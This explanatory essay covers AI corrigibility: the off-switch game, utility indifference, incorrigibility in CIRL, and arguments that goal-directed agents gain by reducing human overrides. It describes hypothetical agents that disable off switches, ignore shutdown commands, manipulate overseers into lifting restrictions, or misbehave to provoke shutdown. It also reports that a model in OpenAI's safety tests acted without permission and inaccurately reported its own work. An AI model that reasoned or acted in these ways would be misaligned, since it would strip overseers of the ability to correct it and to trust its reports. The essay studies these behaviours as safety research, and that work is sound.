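Now suppose the agent is certain that deleting the folder is worth +10. Acting yields 10, and deferring yields 10 × (1 − e). The agent gains nothing by asking if the person never errs, and does worse by asking if she might. An agent certain that the deletion is worth −12 would leave the folder alone, and it would also gain nothing by asking.

Certainty here means certainty about the value of the action. An agent could know exactly what its user cares about and still be unsure whether anyone needs the folder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such an agent could still cause a disaster if the user knows an important fact that it doesn't.

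They also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, with average μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how quickly the person's chance of approving the action rises as the action gets better, averaged over the agent's estimate, and c is the chance that she goes against the agent's best guess. The first term is the value of her knowledge, and the second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were unrelated to whether the action was good. Greater uncertainty raises σ², which makes her knowledge more valuable. If she chooses at random, r is zero.

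Sometimes an agent should not defer. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The same reasoning could lead an agent to disregard an adult's instructions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an agent may ignore a shutdown command if it expects the person to choose badly.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the central result in a different model, where the person first communicates her preferences and the agent uses them to estimate what she values. If she is fully rational, the agent never disables its switch. If her rationality is limited, the agent will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may disable the switch.

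### What if the agent's starting beliefs are wrong?

The calculation protects people only if the agent starts with sensible probabilities. Suppose the agent puts the chance that nobody needs the folder at 0.99, although the evidence supports only 0.6, and the person it could ask errs 5 percent of the time. The agent calculates that asking is worth 9.40 and deleting is worth 9.78, so it deletes the folder. At the correct probability of 0.6, deleting is worth only 1.2 on average, while asking is worth 5.46.

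An agent can also be uncertain about the wrong things. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine designers who tell an agent to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. The designers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling the agent that they are dissatisfied. The agent doesn't know what satisfies people most, so it has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its instructions don't allow for the possibility that satisfaction is the wrong goal. The agent cannot learn about a value that its designers left off the list of possibilities, so a proxy that omits a value causes the same trouble here as in ordinary optimisation.

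*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines this problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader theory behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. The paper finds that if the designers have specified the possible rewards incorrectly, the machine may not obey a shutdown command, even after typical repairs.

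Designers could try to make the agent extremely uncertain, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct, but too much uncertainty would make it ineffective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that agents produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from, so it may be hardest to encourage deferral in the complicated work for which people most want agents.

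### What if people make the same mistake again and again?

The 44 percent limit assumes that the person is equally likely to make either kind of mistake. Let g be the chance that she refuses a useful deletion and b the chance that she approves a harmful one. Deferring then yields

6 × (1 − g) − 4.8 × b

Anthropic's testers approved about 86 percent of dangerous commands. If a person approved harmful deletions at that rate but never refused a useful one, asking her would be worth about 1.87, compared with 1.2 for acting alone. But she would prevent only a small part of the harm, and even a modest drawback to asking would make acting alone better. A person who never approves a harmful deletion is worth asking as long as she refuses fewer than 80 percent of useful ones. An agent can therefore have a reason to defer to either person, even though the first gives the company little protection and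 the second may block most of its useful deletions.

More seriously, the agent may estimate how often a person errs by using the same objective she is trying to correct, just as a judge's mercy looks like a mistake in a study that measures only reoffending. The agent could eventually estimate that she is wrong more than 44 percent of the time and stop deferring to her. A better-designed system would treat repeated disagreement as a sign that its objective might be incomplete, but only if its designers allowed for that possibility.

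### When has the agent learned enough to stop asking?

Each answer the person gives can make the agent more certain about what she wants. The table shows how this changes the decision about the folder.

| Agent's probability that deleting is good | Average value of acting alone | Average value of asking a person who never errs | Error rate above which the agent should act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
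| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |

A person who is wrong 5 percent of the time is worth asking when the agent is 90 percent sure its action is right, but not when it is 99 percent sure. If that confidence is justified, the agent should stop asking, just as an experienced assistant need not check every routine task with a manager. But an agent that is wrongly certain would also stop asking, and people would lose their ability to correct it when they needed it most.

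The agent may also be able to learn whether the files are needed without asking a person. Suppose it can check the folder's access records, which always reveal whether anyone needs them. Checking is worth 6, while asking a person who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 4.92, so the company should be glad if the agent checks. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with an off switch might disable the switch, gather the information, and only then decide whether to continue. Their result rules this out only because the person in their game is the agent's sole source of information about what she values.

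These models also cover a single decision, while a real agent might make thousands for the same person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves the repeated version for future work.

### Can an agent accept correction without calculating whether it is worthwhile?

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. An agent that maximises some quantity will usually produce less of it if it is switched off or given a new goal.

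A corrigible agent must at least tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate the people responsible for it. It should also repair broken safety measures or report them, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too. These requirements apply even when the agent calculates that the people are mistaken.

Soares and colleagues object to penalising an agent for deception and for blocking its off switch, because an agent with a reason to deceive people would look for forms of deception that the penalty does not cover. They compare this approach to repairing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heat. They want an agent that has no reason to look for loopholes.

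They study a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent is rewarded according to its ordinary objective. If somebody does, it gets a separate reward for shutting down. The difficulty is choosing the size of that second reward. In an invented example, finishing a job is worth 10, and people have a 30 percent chance of pressing the button. By giving up 1 unit of value to influence them, the agent can lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent.

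| Reward for shutting down | Do the job normally | Make shutdown less likely | Make shutdown more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent does best by stopping people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent does best by getting them to press it, perhaps by deliberately misbehaving. Setting the reward equal to the value of the job removes both incentives, because the agent then gets the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. This approach is called *utility indifference*.

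Indifference solves only part of the problem. An indifferent agent has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to use any resources to repair it. *Human Control* (2023) notes that such an agent need not ensure that it receives the correct instruction or avoid creating other agents that resist shutdown. An alternative called causal indifference is better at discouraging the creation of such agents, and it encourages the agent to be ready to shut down. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal met all their requirements, even for a single button.

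Later researchers have made progress on the mathematics. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown and does not try to prevent or cause it. An extension covers new agents that it creates. Unlike the off-switch game, the method does not require the agent to be trying to maximise human values already, which nobody knows how to ensure. But a proof about a goal helps only if developers can give a real system that goal, and training may produce a system that pursues something else.

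Correction can also go wrong when people change an agent's goal instead of shutting it down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that learns from people's amendments may have a reason to manipulate them into removing restrictions that limit its score. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites further requirements proposed by Carey and Everitt in 2023, including that an agent keep people informed enough to know when to ask it to shut down.

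The drawback of accepting correction regardless of its value is that people sometimes correct a system that was right. If the person in the folder example were wrong 60 percent of the time, deferring would yield −0.48, and the company would do better to let the agent act alone or to leave every folder in place. The argument for corrigibility is that an agent with a faulty objective may also conclude that people are wrong 60 percent of the time. The company can replace a bad overseer with a better one, but it cannot do so if the agent has already decided whom to ignore.

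### Is an override always a cost to the agent?

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled has a reason to want fewer overrides, almost whatever the goal is. The argument compares what the agent can expect to achieve with and without human intervention:

expected achievement = X − v × L

If X is what the agent would achieve without an override, v is the chance of an override, and L is the average loss from one, the agent can expect to achieve X − vL. Suppose a project is worth 100 by the agent's objective, and there is a 10 percent chance of an override that would reduce its value by 50. The agent can expect to achieve 95. Halving the chance of an override would add 2.5, whether the project is a hospital or a casino.

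The agent's goal must require it to keep running for some time, and the agent must expect no benefit from being overridden. It need not dislike people or value its own survival. Clark admits that under these conditions, the basic claim is nearly true by definition. The claim also doesn't imply that the agent will resist. If reducing the chance of an override would hinder the agent's goal more than help it, the agent does best to comply.

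An agent whose goal includes human welfare cannot achieve it by destroying humanity, but it could still make itself so useful that nobody dares to switch it off, or influence the few people who can. Clark argues that a goal of maximising total welfare would often fail to prevent this, because any harm to a few overseers would be tiny compared with the benefits the agent expects for everyone else. The goal would offer more protection if it counted people's control over their own future as part of everyone's welfare, or if it ruled out manipulation altogether.

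The conclusion reverses if the agent expects correction to be useful. Suppose the override that reduces the agent's achievement by 50 also prevents, on average, a mistake that would have reduced it by 80. A 10 percent chance of an override then adds 3 to the agent's expected achievement, so it has a reason to keep the override available. This can hold even if the agent is certain of its goal, provided it recognises that it might pursue the goal badly. Clark accepts that, under the conditions of the off-switch game, an agent uncertain of its objective may prefer to defer. Clark also accepts that researchers disagree about how often real systems treat their goals as settled.

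The argument also doesn't apply to agents that cannot rank every pair of outcomes. Clark cites a proposal by Thornley to build such gaps into an agent's preferences. For some pairs of outcomes, the agent would neither prefer one to the other nor consider them exactly equal, like the mother who could not compare her teenager's sleep with an afternoon with her seven-year-old. Incomplete preferences are a problem for a planner who wants a single score, but they might help designers build an agent that does not resist shutdown.

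### Do current models accept correction?

In recent tests by OpenAI and simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, advanced models sometimes went beyond what people had authorised, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes two main problems. The model sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor, at times failing to report accurately what it had or had not done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety involves a trade-off. Mint reports that the model was less inclined to give up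 on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

A model might go beyond a task's limits simply because its training rewarded finished work. This is different from resisting shutdown, and it does not show that the model had calculated that people were not worth asking. Inaccurate reports, however, are a serious problem for any form of oversight. The person in the off-switch game can make good decisions because she knows what the machine plans to do, and a misleading description would lead her to make more mistakes.

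OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. That restriction limits what a model can do during training even if it does not accept correction.
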